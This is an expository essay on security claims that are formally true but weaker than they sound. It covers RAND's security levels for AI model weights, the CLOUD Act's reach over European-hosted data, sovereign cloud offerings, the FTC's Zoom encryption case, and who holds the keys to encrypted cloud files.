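# AI Security Claims That Are Formally True but Weaker Than They Sound

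## What a security claim contains

A security claim says what is protected and against whom. It can be true and still mislead. For years, web browsers displayed a small lock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browser and site. The lock accurately showed that the connection was encrypted, but many people took it to mean that they could trust the site. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood the icon's precise meaning. It also reports that nearly all phishing sites (imitations that collect passwords) use HTTPS, so a fake bank page could show the same lock as the real one.

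AI developers now make security claims about something worth far more than a password, the weights of their models.

### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The largest models have so many that the files take up terabytes. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights. They are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. The report cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival rebuilding such a model has to pay for all of that again, while a thief needs only enough computers to run it and the model's architecture (the structure the weights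 fit into), which the weights may reveal.

Theft also takes the model out of its developer's control. A developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts only while the model runs on servers that it controls. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either, since access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", as Google DeepMind (2025) put it. And nobody can recall a copy. By 2024 RAND already knew of one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. For those models there is nothing left to steal.)

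### The six parts of a claim

A complete security claim includes the asset, the protection it has, the attacker it is protected against, the boundary and period within which the protection holds, and the evidence for all this. If a company leaves any part vague, readers fill it in themselves, often generously.

Suppose an AI company publishes this sentence: "We keep our model weights secure from sophisticated attackers, and independent auditors have confirmed it." Each row of the table below changes only one of its six parts.

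| Part | What a reader may assume | What the company may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Every copy of every model | The finished flagship model, but not the copies that researchers use for experiments |
| Property | Nobody can copy, read or alter the weights | The company encrypts the stored files, and decrypts them whenever the model runs |
| Attacker | Foreign intelligence services | Criminal groups from outside the company |
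| Boundary | Everywhere the weights go | The company's own data centre, but not the cloud provider that serves its customers |
| Period | Now and from now on | The week in March when the auditors visited |
| Evidence | Skilled people tried to steal the weights and failed | Auditors read the written policies and interviewed staff |

One weak part is enough to defeat a security claim, no matter how strong the others are. RAND made this point about attacks, noting that if a less secure copy of the weights exists, a thief can take it however well the company guards the other copies. The claim's boundary also matters, because a claim that holds in one setting can fail in another. RAND listed five settings in which a developer may have to protect weights: training, research, use inside the company, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines.

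A fair objection to asking for all six parts in public is that security teams cannot describe their defences in full without helping attackers. RAND accepted that developers hold information they cannot responsibly share. But the objection applies more to some parts than to others. A network diagram would help a thief a good deal, while it is harder to see what a thief would gain from learning the date of an audit or whether the company counts its own employees as possible attackers.

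### Five ways for a claim to fall short

Critics who call a claim a lie when it turns out weaker than it sounded are sometimes right that it was false, because the protection did not exist. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND comparison of security rules across American industries, describes how the US Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own compliance. Audits of a sample in 2019 found missing controls, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A contractor that had vouched for that control without having it made a false statement, even if nobody there knew.

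The lock icon was accurate, but readers took it to mean more than it did. The same is true of many promises about where data is stored. Microsoft stored data in France as it had promised, but one of its executives told the French Senate that he could not guarantee the data would stay out of reach of American orders. Clearer wording helps in these cases, while punishing the speaker would make little sense.

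A narrowed definition, in which the writer uses an established term in a narrower sense than usual, is harder to forgive. Zoom, for example, advertised "end-to-end encryption" for meetings whose keys it held itself. The readers this misleads are often well informed, because they know the usual meaning and apply it. The more settled that meaning was, the closer the claim comes to being false.

A company can also leave some attackers out of scope. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard for protecting model weights, which it activated in May 2025, excludes sophisticated insiders. Such an exclusion may be clear in the full document but missing from the summary that most people read.

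In other cases, nobody carried out the check properly. Mitch and colleagues cite an evaluation of scanners that check compliance with the payment-card industry's security standard. Some scanners did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and businesses with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates. A shop that announced "we passed" was telling the truth, but it may not have known how little the certificate meant.

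An accusation that nobody has proved belongs in none of these groups until the evidence puts it there.

### Who vouches for a claim, and who pays

The evidence behind a claim usually takes the form of a document, and four kinds are common.

A self-declaration is a company's own statement, which takes some staff time to prepare and requires no outside check. The defence contractors are one example of how this can go wrong, and American health care is another. According to Mitch and colleagues, the US health department at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

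A certificate is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation met a published standard. The applicant pays the certifier or testing laboratory. Readers normally see the result and a short description of its scope, but little of the testing behind it.

An audit report describes what the auditor examined, which tests the audit included and where the controls failed. The audited company hires and pays the auditor and often has a say in which systems the audit covers. Customers may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report, in which case the public learns only that it exists.

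A government authorisation is a decision by officials that public bodies may use a product for a given class of data. In FedRAMP, the main American programme for cloud services, the provider generally pays an outside assessor to test the product, and publicly funded officials review the results. The officials accept the remaining risk on the government's behalf and for its purposes. A private customer who faces different attackers may not want to accept the same risk.

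Companies therefore pay for much of the outside scrutiny. This gives assessors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient, though it does not make their findings wrong. That may be why the audits that exposed the contractors and the health organisations were the government's own, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to determine which kind of regime produces the most robust security.

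### RAND's five Security Levels

The attacker is perhaps the easiest of the six parts to leave vague, since "sophisticated" has no agreed meaning. For RAND's 2024 study, researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that should withstand the class of attacks with the same number. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged.

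| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck with moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but significant access |
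| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

To work out what each level requires, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and military takeover. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The researchers then generally placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that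 plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

Each security level adds to the requirements of the one below it. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL3, a company must also reduce the number of people who can access the weights, and give those who still can only software interfaces that make copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and at SL5 the stored weights must be on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

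When a company quotes only the label, readers can easily miss several features of the scale. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The levels also cover only theft, so a system could meet SL3 and still do little to stop an intruder who wants to alter the weights. The definitions are also probabilistic. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while the wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a single attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), twenty independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success.

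A company cannot get a certificate for a level from RAND, which described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that announces SL4 is therefore reporting its own judgement on a disputed question. RAND wrote in 2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and added that the full set of measures would probably require help from the national security community.

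The scale dates from 2024, and attackers have changed since then. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 study's first author, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. This affects the study's classes, because if AI takes over part of the work, $10,000 buys a more dangerous operation than it did when RAND drew up the table.

People still use the framework in 2026, though not always for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the attacker classes and apply them to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, for which they list 44 attack vectors. They now write WSL for the weight levels and ISL for the insight levels, because a company might reasonably choose level 4 for one asset and level 2 for the other, and "level 4" alone no longer identifies which asset is meant.

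The meaning of SL5 has shifted too. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies its asset, property and attacker, and covers much more than RAND did. It applies to research software and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the models, and is meant to prevent sabotage and loss of service as well as theft. Two companies could therefore both promise "SL5" and mean quite different things.

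Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses security levels more loosely. It recommends a level for protecting the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities, but Google may accept weaker protection if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers give similar models. For misuse risks, the framework recommends "Security Level 2+", which is not on RAND's scale. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this level as SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

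In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker could give only a personal estimate of the security levels developers had reached, because nobody had stated them publicly.

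## Local data storage and foreign legal orders

Few AI developers have said publicly which attackers they can withstand, but cloud companies readily name the country where they store customers' data. This promise, called data residency, is fairly easy to keep. Customers may mistake it for legal immunity, which means that a foreign government cannot lawfully compel the provider to hand over the data. The difference matters in Europe, where three American companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee.

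### How an American order reaches a European server

In 2016 a US federal appeals court ruled that a warrant could not make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Dublin. Congress changed the rule in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Its central provision, reproduced in govinfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that control replaced location as the deciding factor. The Act does not define control, but in other kinds of cases American courts have generally asked whether a company has the legal right, or at least the practical ability, to obtain the material.

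Suppose that a hospital in Lyon keeps its files on a server near Paris, and that the server belongs to the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. An American order could reach the files like this:

1. Investigators tell the provider to preserve the hospital's records, so that nobody deletes them in the meantime. Under the American statute on warrants, also on govinfo, this lasts 90 days and they can renew it for another 90. They then ask an American judge for a warrant, and have to show probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction.
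2. They serve the warrant on the parent company in the United States. The parent can object that the warrant is vague or too broad, or ask the investigators to go to the hospital instead.
3. The parent works out whether it controls the files. Richard writes that the CLOUD Act covers data held by American companies' subsidiaries abroad. The parent can object here if it has no means of obtaining readable files, for instance because only the hospital holds the keys.
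4. The parent can also argue that obeying would break European law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The CLOUD Act created a special motion for conflicts of this kind, which the provider must file within 14 days, but it is available only for countries that have signed an agreement with Washington under the Act. Britain has one. France had none in June 2025. Without one, the provider can still ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests, a practice known as comity, but the judge does not have to put European law first.
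5. If the judge upholds the warrant and any appeal fails, the parent must comply or face penalties for contempt of court. It tells its subsidiary to copy the files, or has its own engineers copy them over the network.

Nobody has to enter the building near Paris, and no French judge takes part. The hospital may not learn about the order until much later, because an American judge can forbid the provider from disclosing it.

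American intelligence agencies can also use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which, as Richard describes it, lets them collect foreigners' data from cloud providers based in the United States without a warrant, again wherever the servers are. A provider therefore can't make many of the arguments it could make to a judge in the hospital's case.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

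A French Senate inquiry into public procurement put the question to Microsoft. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the notice summoning the inquiry's members, schedules the hearing for 10 June 2025 at 9 a.m., though some press accounts give another date. The witnesses were Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector.

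The senators asked Carniaux to guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data that public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft through UGAP, France's central purchasing agency. Carniaux replied, "No, I can't guarantee that," according to the Senate's report, which Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access* quotes in English.

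Microsoft's witnesses also said that the company fights requests it considers unfounded and regularly publishes figures on those it receives, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Lagarde added that customers' data had stayed in the EU since January 2025. But the witnesses accepted that Microsoft must obey a valid order. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes their testimony: "If we are compelled, we provide the data." The witnesses said that no such order had so far affected a European company or public body.

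The testimony does not seem to contradict Microsoft's assurances about where European data is stored, although PPC Land took it to contradict years of the company's assurances about European hosting. Lagarde described where the data is stored and Carniaux described what an American court can order, so they can both be right. The senators also asked for a guarantee that no company under American jurisdiction, including Amazon and Google, could honestly have given. Carniaux's answer is therefore better evidence about American law than about Microsoft's conduct.

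### What "sovereign" products add

Providers now sell products that promise more than residency, often under the name "sovereign". The word covers several properties, and a product can deliver one without the others. Richard splits digital sovereignty into three: a state controls its data, whoever hosts and processes that data is reliable, and no foreign state can make suppliers cut customers off.

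A regional data boundary is the most modest product. Microsoft's, finished in 2025, is meant to keep customers' data within the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, described it under oath on 13 May 2026 to an inquiry by the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). A boundary keeps data out of countries it might otherwise pass through, but the American parent retains control, so the hospital in Lyon would be no safer from an American warrant.

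Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026. Julien Lépine, who represents AWS in France, told the same inquiry that it is physically and operationally separate from the rest of AWS, that only European staff handle its daily operations, and that it could keep running if Europe lost its connections to the rest of the world. This separation would presumably make it harder for an American manager to have files copied quietly. But Amazon still owns the system, and European staff and buildings cannot make it legally immune while an American court can order Amazon to give those staff instructions. The summary of *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a Help Net Security interview sponsored by AWS, lists data residency, operational independence and compliance with EU rules, but not legal immunity.

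SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, awards to cloud services. It has about 360 rules, and version 3.2 deals with foreign law directly. The provider must have its head office in the EU. No single non-European entity may hold more than 24% of its capital and voting rights, and non-European entities together may hold no more than 39%. Most administration and maintenance must take place in Europe. Richard reports that by December 2025 more than ten services had qualified, at prices 25% to 40% above those of the same providers' ordinary services.

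These limits exclude American companies as owners, but not as suppliers. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, a French company that offers Microsoft's technology on systems physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology and obtained the qualification in December 2025. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or veto. An American court would struggle to make Google hand over files that only S3NS can reach. But the American government could forbid Google or Microsoft to send software updates. The French services would probably keep running for a while, with newly discovered security flaws unpatched. The Assembly inquiry's final report, *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (Chatelain, 2026), lists interrupted updates among the country's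 vulnerabilities.

European ownership does not fully settle the legal question either. Richard writes that the CLOUD Act can also reach non-American companies with American customers. That may be one reason ANSSI combines the ownership limits with technical and organisational requirements, such as encryption, separation between systems, and a rule that only the qualified provider may work on them.

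| Risk | Regional data boundary | Sovereign cloud with an American owner | SecNumCloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider routinely moves data out of Europe | Removed, if the provider keeps its promise | Removed, if the provider keeps its promise | Removed, if the provider follows the rules |
| Staff outside Europe run the systems | May remain | Removed, by AWS's account | Reduced, since most of this work must happen in Europe |
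| An American court orders the owner to hand over data | Remains | Remains, unless the owner has no technical means of obtaining it | Much reduced, but American business may still expose the provider |
| An American supplier stops sending updates | Remains | Remains | Remains if the service runs American software |

### The dispute over a European certificate

France also wanted its immunity criteria in the EUCS, the certification scheme for cloud services that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been drafting. In 2023, with support from the German and Italian economy ministers, France got a "high+" level with requirements from SecNumCloud into a working draft. Richard recounts that AWS then announced it would invest €7.8 billion in a "sovereign" cloud in Germany, that Germany moved away from the French position, and that American trade associations complained to their government of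 a threat to US economic interests and national security. The "high+" level has been absent from the drafts since April 2024.

Supporters of the criteria can cite ANSSI's view that encryption and similar measures are inadequate on their own, partly because most customers also keep their keys in the cloud. On that view, a top-level certificate that doesn't cover foreign court orders omits a means of access that no firewall can block. Opponents answer that the criteria exclude companies by nationality, which European procurement law and a World Trade Organization agreement allow only for pressing reasons of public interest. ANSSI itself accepts that much public data is of little interest to foreign powers. The French competition authority objects that qualification may cost so much that it shuts out young European companies, which the criteria might otherwise have helped. Such concerns led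 Richard's committee to narrow a bill that would have required immune hosting for all public data. The committee's version covers only sensitive data, starting in 2030.

A certificate could also state which countries' courts can issue orders to the provider and let buyers decide whether that matters to them. This would exclude no providers, and it would stop buyers from mistaking a high security grade for immunity from those orders.

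The French deputy Sabatou, in *Recul en matière de souveraineté numérique*, a written question to the government, says that by 2026 the European Commission had given up on immunity criteria even at the scheme's highest level. The argument has since moved to the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, with four "Union assurance levels" for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) presents these as standards that no American provider can legally meet. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), however, Irion and Zuzanna Warso write that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo. Both could be right if American companies fail the strict levels but few public contracts require them.

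The proposal was still going through the legislative process on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Buyers therefore could not yet rely on an EU-wide certificate to show that a cloud service is immune to foreign orders.

### How often providers hand data over

The providers reply that American orders rarely involve European customers' data. De Bilbao told the Assembly inquiry that the CLOUD Act gives no bulk access, because a judge must approve each demand for content. She said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, and that there had been one case in three years among private companies. Microsoft promises by contract to challenge such requests in court, and has won one case over a FISA order. Arnaud David of AWS testified that his company had never given the American government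 data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. De Bilbao also pointed out that Europe has similar powers. Under a 2023 EU regulation, authorities in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is.

These witnesses spoke under oath and nothing in the record proves them wrong, but outsiders can check very little of their testimony. Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, explained that American law does not let the company publish exact figures for FISA requests, so it gives ranges such as 0 to 500. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, could not see how other companies could give exact counts when some requests are secret. David insisted that AWS's figure covered secret requests too. The companies may be counting different things, since not every request leads to a disclosure. According to the consultancy APCO,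 the inquiry's final report cites Microsoft's figure of 5,587 American requests for data, but readers cannot tell from that total alone how many concerned Europeans or how many produced any data.

Microsoft's account has also changed. In June 2025 its witnesses said that no European company had been affected, but eleven months later de Bilbao mentioned one private company affected in three years. The statements can both be true if the disclosure happened between the two hearings, or if the witnesses were referring to different groups of customers, but the later one still gives customers a weaker assurance.

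The witnesses were least forthcoming about their legal obligations. Chatelain asked whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had upheld the request. De Bilbao again cited Microsoft's court challenges and offered to answer in writing, while David called the situation hypothetical. Only Geraud de Lescazes said plainly that his company obeys judges in the countries where it operates. In France, Google receives nearly 15,000 official requests a year and answers about 80% of them. Chatelain took the lack of a direct answer from the others as a yes. Microsoft's witnesses had also told the Senate yes a year earlier.

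David's better argument was that a company cannot hand over data it cannot access. He said AWS designs its servers so that its own staff have no access to customers' data. If the design works, it protects customers better than any lawsuit could, but it would work equally well wherever the data was stored. Chatelain's report says the effectiveness of such technical barriers has not been demonstrated.

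A low rate of disclosure is also less reassuring for a company that holds data an American prosecutor or intelligence agency would want. Most companies hold no such data, so the low rate among them is weak evidence of the risk to one that does.

### Model weights and the country they are in

If an AI developer truthfully announces that it stores its weights in France, outsiders learn which country's police could enter the building and which laws apply there. They learn much less about whether the weights are subject to foreign legal orders, because that depends mainly on the companies involved.

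An American developer is subject to American courts, even if it keeps the files in France. A French developer that rents servers from an American cloud company is in the same position as the hospital in Lyon, because its weights are customer data that the provider controls. A French developer with its own machines and no American business is much better protected, though mostly because of who owns it and who its customers are.

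A CLOUD Act warrant has to seek evidence of a crime, so it is poorly suited to obtaining a model for its commercial or military value. A government with that aim would more likely use its intelligence powers. A foreign company has fewer chances to object to those and may never learn that they were used.

Storing a copy of a model's weights abroad can expose the weights to another government's demands. Richard cites China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. If an American developer stored a copy of its weights with a Chinese data-centre company, the developer would still be subject to American orders, and the Chinese authorities could also make demands of the data-centre company.

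A developer could keep its master copy of the weights in France and load other copies onto servers in several countries to answer users' requests. "Stored in France" would still be true of the master copy. The storage location also doesn't determine who can log in. The dispute over cloud providers' access to Claude's weights, for example, is about which people can reach them, and an engineer with the right permissions can reach them from another continent.

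## Encryption when the provider holds the keys

The hospital in Lyon would have one good answer to an American order, that its cloud provider cannot read the files. Whether that is true depends on key custody, meaning who holds the decryption keys or can obtain and use them. A customer cannot determine this just from knowing that the provider encrypts the files.

### One message and who can decrypt it

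Suppose a nurse sends a patient's test result to a doctor through an ordinary messaging service. The nurse's phone and the provider's server agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the message with it, which is called encryption in transit. Someone listening in on the hospital's Wi-Fi can't read the message, but the server has the key and decrypts the message when it arrives. The provider can then read, search or copy it.

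The server then encrypts the message with a different key and saves it to a disk, which is called encryption at rest. A thief who steals the disk can't read the message, but the provider can still decrypt it at any time. It does so when the doctor opens the app, then encrypts the message again to send it to the doctor's phone. The provider can truthfully say that it encrypts messages in transit and at rest, even though it can read all of them.

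End-to-end encryption prevents the provider from reading users' messages. Each device keeps its own keys and sends only encrypted data through the service, as the blog post *Does Zoom use end-to-end encryption* (2020) explains. The server cannot decrypt the messages it passes on and stores, so neither an intruder on the server nor a court that orders the provider to hand over its files gets the text. The provider usually still knows who wrote to whom and when.

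### What Zoom promised and what it delivered

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, set out its case against the American video-meeting company Zoom in the complaint *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.*

From at least June 2016, Zoom promised end-to-end encryption in its app, on its website, in its security guides and to customers who asked. Users who hovered over a green padlock during a meeting saw the words "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection." Zoom also told healthcare providers that its encryption helped them comply with American rules on patient data. The promise seems to have helped Zoom sell subscriptions, since the company named "end-to-end AES 256 bit encryption" in a 2017 blog post as one reason for its growth. In July 2019 it had about 600,000 paying customers, and 88% of them were businesses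 with ten or fewer employees, few of which could have checked whether the claim was true.

The FTC alleged that Zoom's servers, some of them in China, kept keys that would let the company access the content of meetings, except those hosted through a product that customers ran on their own servers. Zoom had also claimed since 2015 to use AES, a standard encryption method, with 256-bit keys, but it used 128-bit keys. It had said that it stored recordings encrypted in its cloud once a meeting ended, but they stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

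Two further charges concerned a small program that Zoom secretly installed on Mac computers in 2018. The program bypassed a safety prompt in Apple's Safari browser. It stayed on the computer after users deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. Zoom had described the update that installed it as "minor bug fixes".

Journalists and researchers exposed the encryption gap before the FTC acted. The Intercept (2020) reported on 31 March that Zoom did not support end-to-end encryption for its video meetings. Three days later, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto published *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020). Its researchers recorded the traffic of their own meetings, found a 128-bit key in the computer's memory and used it to decrypt the video. They then intercepted messages between the app and Zoom's servers and saw a server send the key. In a test call between the United States and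 Canada, one participant received the key from a server apparently in Beijing. Citizen Lab warned that Chinese law might oblige Zoom to disclose such keys. According to Citizen Lab's *FAQ on Zoom Security Issues* (2020), Zoom acknowledged that some users outside China had connected to data centres there and said it had taken immediate steps to stop this.

The shorter 128-bit key still has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for anyone to try. Zoom's worse mistake was using AES in a mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns survive. Citizen Lab illustrated this with a picture of a penguin whose outline is still visible after encryption. *Zoom Cryptography and Authentication Problems* (2020) treats ECB as an elementary error, but estimates that probably only a major intelligence agency could have exploited it here. Because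 Zoom had the key, even a perfect cipher would not have kept meetings secret from the company.

### Zoom's defence

On 1 April 2020, Zoom's chief product officer apologised in *The Facts Around Zoom and Encryption for Meetings/Webinars* (Gal, 2020). He accepted that there was "a discrepancy between the commonly accepted definition" of end-to-end encryption and Zoom's use of the term, but denied any intention to deceive. He wrote that if everyone used Zoom's app and nobody recorded the meeting, the sender's device encrypted the content and Zoom did not decrypt it before it reached the recipients' devices. The "ends" were therefore copies of Zoom's software, and some of them ran in Zoom's own cloud, where they decrypted meetings to record or broadcast them, or for people who had dialled in by telephone.

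Gal added that Zoom had controls against unauthorised access and had never built a mechanism to decrypt live meetings for the authorities. That may well be true, but customers choose end-to-end encryption so that they don't have to rely on a provider's assurances about its own conduct.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with a white paper Zoom published in January 2019. According to the FTC, Zoom wrote in it that only authenticated participants with the necessary key could decrypt a meeting. That is roughly the ordinary definition of end-to-end encryption, and Zoom's system did not meet it.

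Zoom's "end-to-end" claim was at best true under a narrowed definition, and in the white paper it was false. Its "256-bit" claim was also false, as the Canadian test showed independently of the FTC. The 60-day delay in encrypting recordings remains an allegation because Zoom settled without admitting it.

### The settlement and the dissents

The FTC announced the settlement in November 2020. According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), the order lasts 20 years, forbids Zoom from misrepresenting its security, and requires a full security programme that an outside assessor checks every two years. Zoom paid nothing, though the FTC said each later violation could cost it up to $43,280. *Zoom settles FTC case accusing it of privacy missteps with no fine* (Morris, 2020) reports that, before the settlement, Zoom had bought the encryption company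 Keybase and, in late October, begun to offer real end-to-end encryption.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Chopra (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that small businesses which had relied on the false claims got no refund, no release from their contracts and no notice. He thought that deception had helped Zoom win its market and that the order let it keep the gains. He also doubted that outside assessors would catch much, since the FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated an earlier order while the accounting firm PwC was monitoring it. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted a privacy programme as well as a security one. The majority replied that a court would probably not grant more, that a lawsuit would delay protection for hundreds of millions of users, and that the press had already told customers what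 happened.

The majority had a point about speed, but a letter to each paying customer would have been better than relying on press coverage, and would have cost Zoom little. The FTC received 12 public comments and made the order final on 19 January 2021. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Slaughter (2021) complained that the FTC had not changed a word of the order. She noted that American prosecutors had meanwhile charged a Zoom employee with helping to monitor and censor users on behalf of China. She did not allege that the employee had used meeting keys, but the charge is a reminder that if a provider can decrypt meetings, particular people who work there can too.

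### Four ways to keep the keys to cloud files

A cloud service normally encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key. A separate key service protects the master key and unlocks data keys on request. Someone can therefore read a file without ever seeing the master key, by getting the key service to unlock that file's data key.

The hospital in Lyon could choose among four arrangements:

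| Arrangement | Who can decrypt alone | Whom a court can usefully compel | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider creates and manages the keys | The provider, and the hospital through its account | The provider | Nothing in convenience |
| The hospital supplies a key and the provider stores it | The provider and the hospital | The provider, until the hospital deletes the key from the provider's service | Little, but it has to look after its own copy of the key |
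| An external key service holds the key | Nobody, if separate parties hold the files and the key, except that the provider can read files while working on them | The provider and the key service together, or the provider for files in use | Some speed, some cloud features, and all access when the key service fails |
| The hospital encrypts files before upload | The hospital | The hospital | Search, previews, virus scans and any other work on the files in the cloud, and rescue if it loses the key |

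Customers most easily misread "bring your own key", the sellers' name for an arrangement in which the customer supplies a key and the provider stores it. A hospital that has generated its own key may reasonably feel in control, and it can make its files on the provider's service unreadable by deleting the key there. Until it does, however, the provider has both the files and a working key. Providers often keep such keys in tamper-resistant hardware that will not release them even to staff, but the provider can still use a key inside the hardware to decrypt files. The hardware therefore protects better against someone trying to steal the key than against an order requiring the provider to decrypt the files.

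An external key service lets the hospital see and reject individual requests to unlock files. This helps only if the provider does not also control the key service. If a second American company runs it, investigators can serve warrants on both companies. A hospital that runs its patient database in the cloud also has to approve requests all day, so the provider's machines hold readable data throughout the day.

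Encrypting before upload is the only one of the four that lets the provider say it cannot obtain readable files. It also severely limits the service, because the provider can then only store the files. Zoom had the same problem with telephone callers and cloud recordings, which was a fair reason to hold keys but not to call the result end-to-end encrypted. The hospital must also trust whoever writes its encryption software, since a bad update could leak the keys.

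### Stored recovery keys and court orders

Providers also store keys because customers lose them. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, is on by default on many Windows computers, and users can back up a recovery key to Microsoft's cloud. In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026), investigators in Guam had obtained a search warrant in an inquiry into alleged pandemic unemployment fraud. Microsoft confirmed the handover (HotHardware, *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*). Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes it as the first known case of its kind.

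The investigators already had the laptops and needed only the keys from Microsoft. Microsoft says it gets about 20 such requests a year, and HotHardware adds that the company often cannot help because the user never backed up the key with it. The same software can keep the police out of one laptop but not another, depending on where the spare key is stored. BitLocker still protects the data on a lost or stolen computer, as Microsoft designed it to do. Microsoft's claim was honest, but owners who also expected BitLocker to keep out investigators with a warrant read too much into it.

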